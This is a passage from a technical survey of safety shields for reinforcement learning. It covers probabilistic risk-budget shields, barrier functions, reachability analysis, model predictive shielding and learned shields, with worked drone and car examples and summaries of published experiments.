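The shield permits a choice if the total stays at or below $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$, the slack at the start. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions. The pessimistic shield uses the largest possible risks instead. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than the most dangerous policy, and permits risky choices only when this total reaches $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$, where $V_{\max}(s_0)$ is the largest possible risk at the start.

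In the three-step trip with a 20% limit, the slack is 0.1. The optimistic shield permits the first extra risk, which adds 0.09 to the optimistic total, but blocks the second because adding another 0.081 would exceed the slack. The pessimistic shield blocks the first risk because the policy has not yet taken a safe step. The safe step that replaces it adds 0.081 to the safety total, which is more than the 0.071 required, so the shield permits the second risk. The total risk is 19% with either shield.

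Neither shield does as well at the fork. The optimistic shield permits a right turn at both junctions, since each turn adds $0.5\times1=0.5$, which equals the slack. The pessimistic shield blocks both right turns, so the rover never crashes but also takes none of the risk the designer was willing to accept.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, where weak safety means that the choices along any one path are always consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it intervenes only while the choices so far are still consistent with some unsafe policy. Delta-shields guarantee neither weak safety nor weak permissiveness in general.

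Saturated shields lie between the two. A saturated shield is strongly safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield allows right turns only at junction 1 and another only at junction 2. A third allows a right turn at either junction, but with a probability of at most one half. A saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, so the designer has to choose which safe policies to give up.

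Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, but they can approximate one incrementally. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of an agent's past choices. For each choice, they calculate the worst risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice, and they add it only if this risk stays within the limit. If a right turn at junction 1 comes first in the log, they add it and later reject the right turn at junction 2. The order of the log therefore matters, because allowing a risky choice with no benefit early on can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

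The shield can also start with no log and add choices while the agent is in use, but it must wait until each trip ends to add them. If it added choices during a trip, it would accept a right turn at whichever junction the rover reached, and so would again allow the reckless policy.

### How much each shield allows

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered system that serves requests, and two drone deliveries. They applied each shield to three fixed policies: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and a random one. The table shows the results for the greedy policy in the two drone tasks with a limit of 20%. "Allowed" is the share of the policy's choices that the shield left unchanged over the first 50 steps.

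| Shield | Guarantees the limit | Smaller task: risk | Allowed | Larger task: risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Absolute | yes | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Delta-shield with a fixed extra risk instead of a factor | no | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | no | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
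| Built from a log | yes | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built during use | yes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | yes | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% |

The figures for the optimistic shield and the shield built during use come from repeated simulation, which is why the optimistic shield's figure is slightly above the risk without a shield. The pessimistic shield was no more useful than an absolute one here. The optimistic shield often exceeded the risk limit by a wide margin. With a limit of 1% in the smaller drone task, the greedy policy still had a risk of 16.1%. Shields built from a log allowed three to five times as many choices as the absolute shield and stayed within the limit.

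The gains were smaller elsewhere. For the random policy in the smaller drone task, a shield built from a million logged steps allowed 72.2% of the policy's choices at every limit tested, the same as the absolute shield. There was probably so little to learn from the log because a random policy rarely repeats a long history. The version that ignores history allowed 81.2% of this policy's choices at the 20% limit. The delta-shield with a fixed extra risk did well in the larger drone task, but in many cases it behaved either like an absolute shield or like no shield, and it gave the designer no way to predict which it would do.

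These experiments used fully trained policies and measured how many choices each shield allowed. They do not show how much reward a learner would earn if it trained with such a shield from the start.

Computing the smallest risks took less than a second in every task, and even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, so speed was not a serious obstacle. For models too large to solve in advance, Heck and colleagues point to a 2023 method by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues that computes risks while the agent is running. It saves computation by covering only a limited number of steps from the current situation, which leaves out states the agent cannot reach soon. But checking one decision at a time still lets risks accumulate.

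### A risk budget in the state

Another way to limit the total risk is to make the remaining risk part of the state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall proposed this in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop it further. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. Whenever it chooses an action, it also assigns a new budget $v(s')$ to each state that could come next. With a current budget of $y$, the shield requires

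$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s')\ge\beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk from $s'$, and equals 1 if $s'$ is already a violation. (If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the first condition applies to their average.) The first condition ensures that the average budget never grows. The second ensures that the agent always has a way to continue. Since a violation costs a full budget of 1, the probability of a violation cannot exceed the budget at the start.

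Suppose the drone in the wind example is at 3B with a risk budget of 3% for the rest of its flight, and is about to hover. A gust would carry it to 4B, where even the safest action has a 5% risk, so it must reserve a budget of 5% for that case. This leaves $(0.03-0.05\times0.05)/0.95$, or about 2.89%, for the case where no gust comes. Each further hover reduces the budget a little more. After 17 hovers without a gust, the remaining budget is too small for another, and the drone has to fly north. The total risk from 17 hovers is 2.9%, and an 18th would raise it just above 3%. The shield with a 3% threshold per decision would allow the drone to hover at 3B indefinitely.

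Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe. They also prove that, with an exact $\beta$ and under mild conditions, restricting the learner to such policies costs no reward compared with the best safe policy. This seems to contradict the impossibility theorem, but the shield has information that the theorem rules out. At the fork, the rover must divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows where the diversion will send it. It can assign a budget of 1 to junction 1 and 0 to junction 2, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it cannot assign 1 to both. The assignment commits the rover to a plan for the junction it does not reach. (A hierarchy that splits a risk limit between subgoals faces a similar choice.)

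This approach makes learning harder because the learner has to choose budgets as well as actions. It also means that a shield cannot simply be added to an existing policy. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the budgets, so the trained policies are not guaranteed to reach the optimum that the proof allows.

### Rules about future safety

A single budget limits the probability of one kind of violation. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to rules that contain one probability inside another. Its main example requires at least a 90% chance that the agent always stays in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of never entering an unsafe state. A designer might use such a rule to limit how often a human has to take over, where the human must intervene once the chance of staying safe falls below 60%.

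To enforce the rule, the method stores a probability for each part of the rule that refers to the future and a yes or no for each condition on the current state. The learner updates these values as it acts, much as the drone updates its budget. If the learner proposes a choice that would break the rule, the program blends it with a choice known to be safe until the result obeys the rule. The paper proves that every policy used during training obeys the rule and that the best policy the shield allows is also the best safe policy overall.

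The experiments covered a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and two versions of Pacman, the larger with more than 100,000 states even after simplification. In each, the learner trained under the rule above and under a looser one with 0.5 in place of 0.9. The paper reports only the rewards and relies on the proof to establish safety. This is reasonable if the program matches the proof, but the experiments do not test whether it does. They also do not compare the method with any others. They mainly show that the computation is feasible for models of this size.

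### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations depend on knowing the probabilities. If gusts come 10% of the time instead of 5%, a drone at 4B has twice the risk that its shield calculated. A designer can estimate the probabilities from data, but an estimate that is too low makes the shield too permissive.

The shields in *Robust Shielding* use an interval for each probability instead of a single estimate. They calculate an action's risk using the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals. The budget works as before, except that the weighted sum has to stay below $y$ for every combination within the intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, the limit on violations holds in the real environment.

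The intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which is standard in statistics. Suppose a drone takes the same action in the same cell 100 times without meeting a gust. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of a gust still extends up to 3.6%. All of a shield's intervals must be right at once, so the designer must divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With 1,000 intervals, the upper end of this one rises to about 10%, and lowering it to 0.05% takes about 20,000 trials without a gust.

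Data alone also cannot prove that an event never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples can show, at the chosen confidence level, that no possible outcome is missing from the data.

The experiments used two variants each of media streaming, the bomb grid and Pacman, and compared the method with a simpler shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The simpler shield often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit wherever they could be built, and as the data grew, their rewards approached those of a shield with full knowledge. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals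 so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to detect a small excess over the limit. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the simpler shield fails than that the robust one always succeeds. To establish that the robust shield always succeeds, the designer has to rely on the proof and its assumptions. The method also needs many samples of every action in every safety-relevant state, including dangerous ones, which is practical in a simulator but much less practical with a real drone next to a building.

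## How are shields built for continuous systems and unknown dynamics?

The shields described so far store a list of permitted actions for every state. This works for a drone on a grid, but a real car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't all be listed. If the designer has a model of how the car moves, the three main ways to build a shield are control barrier functions, reachability analysis and model predictive shielding. Without a model, the designer has to learn the shield from data, and proofs of safety are rare.

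Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle on a straight road. The gap is $x$ metres, the speed is $v$ metres per second, and the action is the acceleration $a$. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second every second, so the car needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. As before, the constraint function is minus the gap, $g=-x$.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is zero or positive where the car can stay safe, and negative elsewhere. (The sign is the opposite of $g$'s.) A suitable function for the car is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop:

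$$h = x-\frac{v^2}{10}.$$

The shield accepts an action only if $h$ does not fall too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the obstacle $h$ may drop quickly, and at zero it may not drop at all. If the car always obeys this condition, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that the shield checks continuously.

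For the car, $h$ changes at the rate $-v(1+a/5)$, so the condition becomes

$$a\le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

Let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. At 30 metres and 10 metres per second, $h$ is 20 and the car may accelerate by up to 5 metres per second squared. At 19 metres and 12 metres per second, $h$ is 4.6 and the limit is about $-3.1$, so the car has to brake. When $h$ reaches zero, the limit is $-5$, which is the brakes' maximum. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the shield intervene earlier and more gently. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the car at 30 metres could hold its speed but not accelerate.

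If the learner proposes an action $a_0$ that breaks the condition, the shield looks for the closest action that satisfies it:

$$\min_a \lVert a-a_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top a\ge b.$$

Here $w$ and $b$ depend on the state. The condition has this linear form whenever the action enters the equations of motion linearly. For the braking car, the optimisation lowers the acceleration to the limit. If the action also includes steering, $w$ shows how much each control helps, and the correction relies most on the more helpful one. Engineers call such a shield a safety filter.

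Finding $h$ is harder than solving the optimisation. If $h$ were the gap $x$, the condition would be $v\le\alpha x$. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$ whatever the driver does with the pedals at that moment, so once the car broke this condition, no action could restore it at once. The function can also be too cautious. If the designer assumed brakes half as strong, the car at 12 metres per second would have to keep 28.8 metres clear instead of 14.4. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes, a safe set that is smaller than necessary makes the filter intervene earlier and more often, which hurts performance. The filter in that work also evaluates $h$ and its slope several hundred times per second, and any error in the slope directly affects the command.

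### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set, so the designer doesn't have to guess a barrier function. For each state, it finds the worst value of $g$ that lies ahead if the car acts as well as it can:

$$V(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_{t\ge0}\, g(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The states with $V(s)\le0$ form the viability kernel. With time in steps and $f(s,a)$ as the next state, $V$ satisfies

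$$V(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

In words, the worst value is either the present one or the worst that follows the best action. An algorithm can start with $V=g$ at every point of a fine grid and apply this equation until the values stop changing. To allow for wind, it takes the largest $V$ over all possible gusts before it picks the best action. This is the same two-player game as before, but the outcome is a margin of safety instead of a win or a loss. In continuous time, the equation is called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

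For the car, $V$ can be found by hand. The best policy is full braking, which leaves a gap of $x-v^2/10$, so $V=v^2/10-x$. This equals $-h$, so the barrier function above already described the largest safe set. In general, a designer can compute $V$ first and use $-V$ as the barrier function if $-V$ is smooth enough. Alternatively, the shield can let the learner choose its actions while $V$ is well below zero and take over with the safest action as $V$ approaches zero.

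The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid over the car's two variables has 10,000 points. A drone has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), so its grid would have $10^{24}$ points.

The equation for $V$ resembles the one reinforcement learning solves for reward, but with a maximum instead of a sum. A neural network can therefore learn an approximate $V$ from experience, without a grid. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), researchers have used this approach for walking robots, interactive driving and aircraft manoeuvres. In two of the methods it covers, ISAACS and MAGICS, the safety policy trains against a simulated opponent. The resulting filters kept a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state upright while people pulled hard on it.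 Another method, which includes the agent's changing beliefs about other drivers' intentions, made the filter less cautious in scenarios from a large dataset of recorded traffic.

These results are empirical. The proof behind $V$ holds only for the exact function, and a network can be wrong in states that were rare in training.

### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding computes no safe set in advance. It needs a simulator and a default policy, and it checks only the state that the car is about to enter. The method comes from a 2021 paper by Osbert Bastani. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as follows:

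1. The learner proposes an action $a$ in state $s$.
2. The shield predicts the next state $f(s,a)$.
3. From that state, it simulates the default policy for up to $N$ steps.
4. If the simulated car reaches a safe standstill without a violation, the predicted state is recoverable and the shield lets the action through. Otherwise the car takes the default policy's action.

Suppose the shield on the car makes one decision per second and its default policy is full braking.

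| Second | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Proposed acceleration | Predicted gap and speed | Needed to stop (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | +2 | 19 m, 12 m/s | 14.4 | allow |
| 2 | 19 | 12 | +2 | 6 m, 14 m/s | 19.6 | brake fully |
| 3 | 9.5 | 7 | 0 | 2.5 m, 7 m/s | 4.9 | brake fully |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 m, 2 m/s | 0.4 | allow |

In the first second, the shield simulates braking with a gap of 19 metres and a speed of 12 metres per second. The gap shrinks to 9.5 metres, then to 5, and the car stops in the third simulated step with 4.6 metres to spare. With $N=2$, the car would still be moving when the simulation ended, so the shield would have to reject a safe action.

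As with the winning region, an action that the shield allows leads from one recoverable state to another. If the shield rejects the action, the car takes the first step of a rescue that the previous simulation showed to work, so the next state is recoverable too. The guarantee covers both training and later use, and it is absolute if the simulator is exact. But if the road were icy and the brakes could slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, the car at 19 metres would need 24 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second, even though the shield had checked every step.

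Barrier functions usually require smooth dynamics written as equations. A simulator can be any program, and the shield runs it along only one path per decision, so the computation does not grow steeply with the number of variables. The safe set can be smaller than the viability kernel, though, because the default policy may be unable to keep the car safe when it starts in some parts of the kernel.

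The default policy also does not take the task into account. In the second row of the table, the shield braked at 5 metres per second squared, although 3 would have been enough. The car would then have been travelling at 9 metres per second with 8.5 metres left, and it needed 8.1 metres to stop. On an open field, the shield would stop the car in front of an obstacle that the car could have driven round.

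### Planning a better rescue

Dynamic model predictive shielding, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, keeps the recoverability test but replaces the response to a rejected action. A planner searches for the next $n$ actions that earn the most reward while every state on the way stays recoverable:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n}\;\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)\quad\text{subject to } s_0,\dots,s_n \text{ recoverable}.$$

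$Q$ is the learner's estimate of the reward that follows the last planned action. It lets the planner account for things beyond its horizon, such as a puddle on one side of the goal that would slow the car later. The car carries out only the first action, then plans again if the learner's next proposal is also unsafe. If the planner finds no plan, the default policy takes over, so the safety proof still holds.

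Banerjee and colleagues use "recovery regret" to measure how much return is lost when the shield intervenes. In each state where it does, they take the best achievable return and subtract the return from taking the shield's action once and acting optimally afterwards. Recovery regret is the average of this difference over the states the agent visits, with zero for states where the shield does nothing. They prove that, under mild assumptions, their method's recovery regret is at most of order $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the horizon, for a planner that approaches the best plan as its search grows without limit. The bound falls exponentially with the horizon, but slowly if $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\gamma^n$ is 0.59 for the five-step horizon in their experiments and 0.35 for ten steps. The bound also leaves out a constant factor, so a designer cannot use it to calculate how much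 reward a real planner will lose.

The experiments covered 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Five tasks had fixed surroundings, and neither version of the shield had to intervene in any of them. The other eight, shown in the table, had moving obstacles or rotating circular walls with small openings. One kind of robot could accelerate in any direction, and the other had two driven wheels.

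| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, ordinary | Dynamic | Return, ordinary | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall | any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
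| One rotating wall | two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two rotating walls | two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick rotating walls | two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Banerjee and colleagues report 76% fewer interventions and 29% higher returns than with ordinary model predictive shielding, the next best method. The 76% matches the table's averages of 21.3 against 90.4 interventions per episode. The 29% depends on how one averages tasks with different reward scales, and plain averages over all 13 tasks give about 40%. The gains also varied by task. With the thick walls, the ordinary shield kept pushing the first robot back out of the gate and it rarely got through, whereas the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles still needed about 105 interventions per episode with the planner.

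For comparison, the two methods that limit expected cost had between 1.7 and 12.1 violations per episode on these eight tasks, and a method with a plain penalty had between 0 and 3. None of the three methods earned a positive return on any task, because their policies learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The planner is slow. It took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, and in that time a car at 12 metres per second travels almost 5 metres. Banerjee and colleagues ran unoptimised code on a single processor core, so the planner could be made faster. Needing an exact, deterministic model is a more serious limit. Other researchers have extended ordinary model predictive shielding to random dynamics, and Banerjee and colleagues expect their version can be extended in the same way.

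### Learning a shield from failures

Without a model or simulator, the simplest source of information about danger is past failure. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2021) was an early method that used this information. It trains a task policy, a recovery policy for getting out of danger, and a critic that estimates the risk of each action from earlier data. When the estimated risk of the task policy's action is above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. This resembles model predictive shielding, but a learned estimate replaces the simulation, so the method's safety is supported by experiments rather than a proof.

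Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, keep the two-player game but learn the model for it. Their algorithm stores the agent's experience as a tree of action and observation sequences, and merges two points in the tree if what followed them matches for long enough. After a merge, a crash that followed one point is treated as possible after the other, so the shield can block some mistakes before the agent has made them. The algorithm rebuilds the shield regularly as the agent learns.

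The shield has to allow actions the agent has never tried, since blocking them would prevent learning. The first failure of each kind can therefore still happen. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned model reproduces all the behaviour of the real system. They argue that it eventually will if the agent tries every action the shield allows and its episodes are long enough. They observed fewer failures during training but did not prove that the shield guarantees this reduction.

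The tests covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. In a small grid shared with another robot, the shield reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing task, it reduced the average by about 77%, from 180. The effect on the finished controllers varied. In a taxi task, controllers trained with a shield were safe in every test episode, compared with 57% of episodes for those trained without one. In the shared grid, controllers trained with a shield were safe in 73% of episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without one, probably because the algorithm had merged situations that were different and so blocked useful exploration. The shield increased computing time by up to about two and a half hours per run.

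The method needs observations that fall into a limited number of categories. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a post-shield called ADVICE, which compares each new action with similar past ones. The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes with no protection. A neural network then learns to represent pairs of states and actions as points in a space, where safe pairs are close together and far from unsafe ones. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the five nearest recorded pairs and accepts the action if at least four are safe. Otherwise it tries a range of alternatives and picks the safe one with the highest expected reward. The required number of safe neighbours rises after a run of violations and falls after a period with few or no violations.

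Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE in simulated tasks where a robot car had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles among obstacles. They report about 50% fewer violations than with the best competing methods, averaged over three runs. This comparison covers episodes 1,000 to 2,000 and leaves out the unprotected first thousand, when one competing method was already reducing its violations. A shield trained in one environment also cut violations by more than half in a similar one, so the unprotected episodes would be easier to accept if a designer could run them in simulation.

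Their theory gives a statistical bound. If the safe and unsafe groups on the map are separated by a margin $m$ and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of misjudging a pair is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With a margin of three standard deviations, this bound is about 1.1%. It applies to a single judgment, so errors can add up over an episode, and it assumes normally distributed noise, which a learned map may not have. If ADVICE finds no safe alternative, it lets the original action through, whereas model predictive shielding always has a backup ready. ADVICE also labels an action unsafe only if a collision follows immediately. The braking car's decisive mistake happens seconds earlier, so the shield can recognise it only if it happens to resemble the last action before the collision.

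### Staying where the model is reliable

An agent can avoid many of these failures if it learns a model of the dynamics and practices avoiding danger there. But a learned model is unreliable in states the agent has not visited. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train their safety filter to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. They fit several neural networks to the same initial data and regard the model as reliable only where the networks roughly agree. The filter then trains entirely inside the model, where it receives a point for each step in the region that is both safe and reliable, and a large penalty for leaving that region. The agent then uses the filter while it collects new data in the real environment. The new data enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can be less strict.

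The filter corrects actions through the same small optimisation as a barrier function, but it learns the inequality $w^\top a\ge b$ instead of deriving it from equations. In each state it outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, and

$$w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},\qquad b=\big(2\lVert u\rVert-1\big)\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s entries. Suppose the car's pedals are a single number from $-1$ (full braking) to $1$ (full acceleration). An output of $-0.1$ permits everything up to $0.8$, an output of $-0.5$ permits only braking or coasting, and $-0.9$ requires braking at 80% or more. Training includes a small charge for the length of $u$, which discourages unnecessary restrictions.

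Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole and reach a goal at the edge of what was physically possible, and the method failed at most once per run. The second was a two-legged walking robot with 17 state variables. On both tasks, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than a Lagrangian method, an earlier learned filter and a learner with no safety mechanism, though the last of these earned the highest returns. On the walking robot, the method's policy did about as well as the Lagrangian one but then stopped improving, which suggests the reliable region grows too slowly when there are many variables.

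The low failure counts are empirical, though Eisele and colleagues do derive a lower bound on the average time to failure from the filter's value estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a value of 90 out of a possible 100 implies an average of at least 298 steps. The bound holds only if the estimate is correct and the learned model matches reality. The method also needs initial data, and the failure counts exclude any failures that occurred while those data were collected.

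A shield built from a rough model can still be useful. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a shield that also enforces progress towards a goal, which shields for safety properties cannot do. It counts how often the policy passes up a chance to make progress and raises the probability of helpful actions as that count grows. For a known finite model, they prove that the shielded agent meets its specification. They also tested the shield on a simulated lunar lander with eight continuous state variables and hidden dynamics. They could not compute a provably correct shield for it, so they built one from a two-dimensional grid in which every thruster command moves the lander exactly one cell. The underlying policy could land safely, but not necessarily on the pad. With the strength of the shield's interventions well tuned, the lander landed quickly and safely on the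 pad in 87% of 200 simulated runs.

A learned filter can come with a safety proof if the dynamics are simple enough. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the steps of the optimisation into a neural network and learns its parameters by reinforcement learning, without a model of the dynamics. It provides a safety certificate for systems with linear dynamics, where the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the action. This is roughly true of a car braking in a straight line, but not of one that is skidding.

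## How does a shield change what the agent learns?

A shield keeps an agent safe during training, but it also changes the experience the agent learns from. If a drone's shield turns every attempt to fly east into a move north, the drone never learns what flying east does. It may still learn its task well, depending mainly on how the shield picks replacement actions and which action the learning algorithm credits with the reward.

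### A new decision process

A fixed post-shield preserves the Markov property. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the shield passes to the environment when the learner proposes $a$ in state $s$. The next state has probabilities $P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a))$ and the reward is $r(s,\phi(s,a))$, so both depend only on $s$ and $a$. The shield and the environment therefore form a new Markov decision process, and any algorithm proven to converge on all Markov decision processes also converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same argument for pre-shields, where the new process is the original one without the unsafe actions.

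The learner may also need the shield's memory as an input. In the hot-water tank, the same action at the same water level can have different results depending on when the valve last moved, so the learner needs that timing too. For a rule such as "never hit the building", the drone's position is enough.

The argument fails if the shield changes during training. Suppose the shield at cell 2B of the small windy grid replaces east with north for the first thousand flights and with hovering after that. The learner's estimate for east then mixes the results of two actions. A shield may choose its replacements at random, but Alshiekh and colleagues require the probabilities to stay constant. Their proof therefore does not cover the learned shields of Waga and colleagues, which are rebuilt as the agent gains experience, or ADVICE, which becomes stricter after a run of violations.

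*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that connects shields to standard training programs. One option replaces an unsafe action with the safe action that the learner currently rates highest. This disrupts the learner's choices as little as possible, but the replacement can change as the ratings do. A changing shield can still work in practice. If it eventually stops changing, the convergence argument applies from then on, as long as the learner keeps updating enough to correct its old estimates.

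### How good is the best shielded policy?

Convergence alone does not show that the agent has learned a good policy, since learning would also converge under a shield that kept the drone on the ground. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in tasks where the probability of failure must be exactly zero, a perfect filter does not reduce the agent's long-run performance. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that replaces every action that could take the agent out of the viability kernel (in its stricter sense) and leaves every other action alone.

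The proof compares two problems. In one, the learner may propose anything, and the filter corrects it. In the other, the learner may choose only safe actions. Let $U(s)$ be the most reward the agent can still expect from state $s$. Every safe action passes through the filter unchanged, and every unsafe one becomes a safe one, so the same set of actions reaches the environment in both problems:

$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a))\,U(s')\Big\}=\max_{a\text{ safe}}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')\Big\}.$$

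Both problems therefore give the same equation for $U$, which has only one solution. So if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter stays on after training.

The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. A rover barred from the icy shortcut still loses 2 units of reward per trip. The theorem also requires a perfect filter. If the filter assumes brakes half as strong as the real ones, the most a car can learn is the best way to drive while keeping twice the necessary distance. The theorem describes what the agent eventually learns but doesn't cover how long learning takes.

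Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driven wheels. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. The car's 40 or more sensor readings were far too many for a reachability grid, so they trained a fallback policy and a safety estimate by reinforcement learning. They then built two filters from these:

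- The value-based filter relied directly on the learned safety estimate.
- The rollout-based filter used the same test as model predictive shielding, with the trained fallback policy and a horizon of 100 steps.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimization, which limits expected cost, or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at each violation. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final returns of these two unfiltered methods.

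The violation counts cover only training on the driving task, which took 100,000 or 150,000 steps. They leave out the two million simulated steps used to train the filter's fallback policy. This extra training is acceptable if a simulator is available, and one filter can serve many tasks in the same environment. But the experiment does not show that a real car could learn both the fallback policy and the driving task without crashing.

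### Which action gets the credit?

With a pre-shield, the learner's choice is always the action that the agent carries out, so there is no doubt about where the reward belongs. With a post-shield, the two can differ. Suppose the drone at 2B proposes east, the shield sends it north, and it arrives safely at 2C. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q$ of the return from each action in each cell and moves it part of the way towards a target:

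$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+0.5\,\big(\text{target}-Q(s,a)\big).$$

The target is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next cell. If the step has a reward of $-1$, the best estimate at 2C is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is $-1+0.9\times10=8$. Before the flight, the estimates at 2B are 10 for east and 4 for north. If the learner punishes the unsafe proposal, the reward for east is $-5$ instead of $-1$, and the target for east falls to 4. The table shows the estimates after one correction and after a second identical one.

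| Action credited | East, after one | North, after one | East, after two | North, after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed only (east) | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Executed only (north) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Both | 9 | 6 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Both, with a punishment for east | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 |

Only punishing the proposal makes the learner prefer north after two corrections. If only the proposal is credited, the learner doesn't learn that north worked. Crediting both actions moves both estimates towards 8, so the learner ends up with no preference between them.

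If the algorithm credits only the executed action, its estimate for east stays at 10, a return the drone can never collect. Because Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next cell, this error also spreads to the cells from which the drone can reach 2B. The algorithm can prevent this spread by also passing the next action through the shield when it calculates a target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its version of the method.

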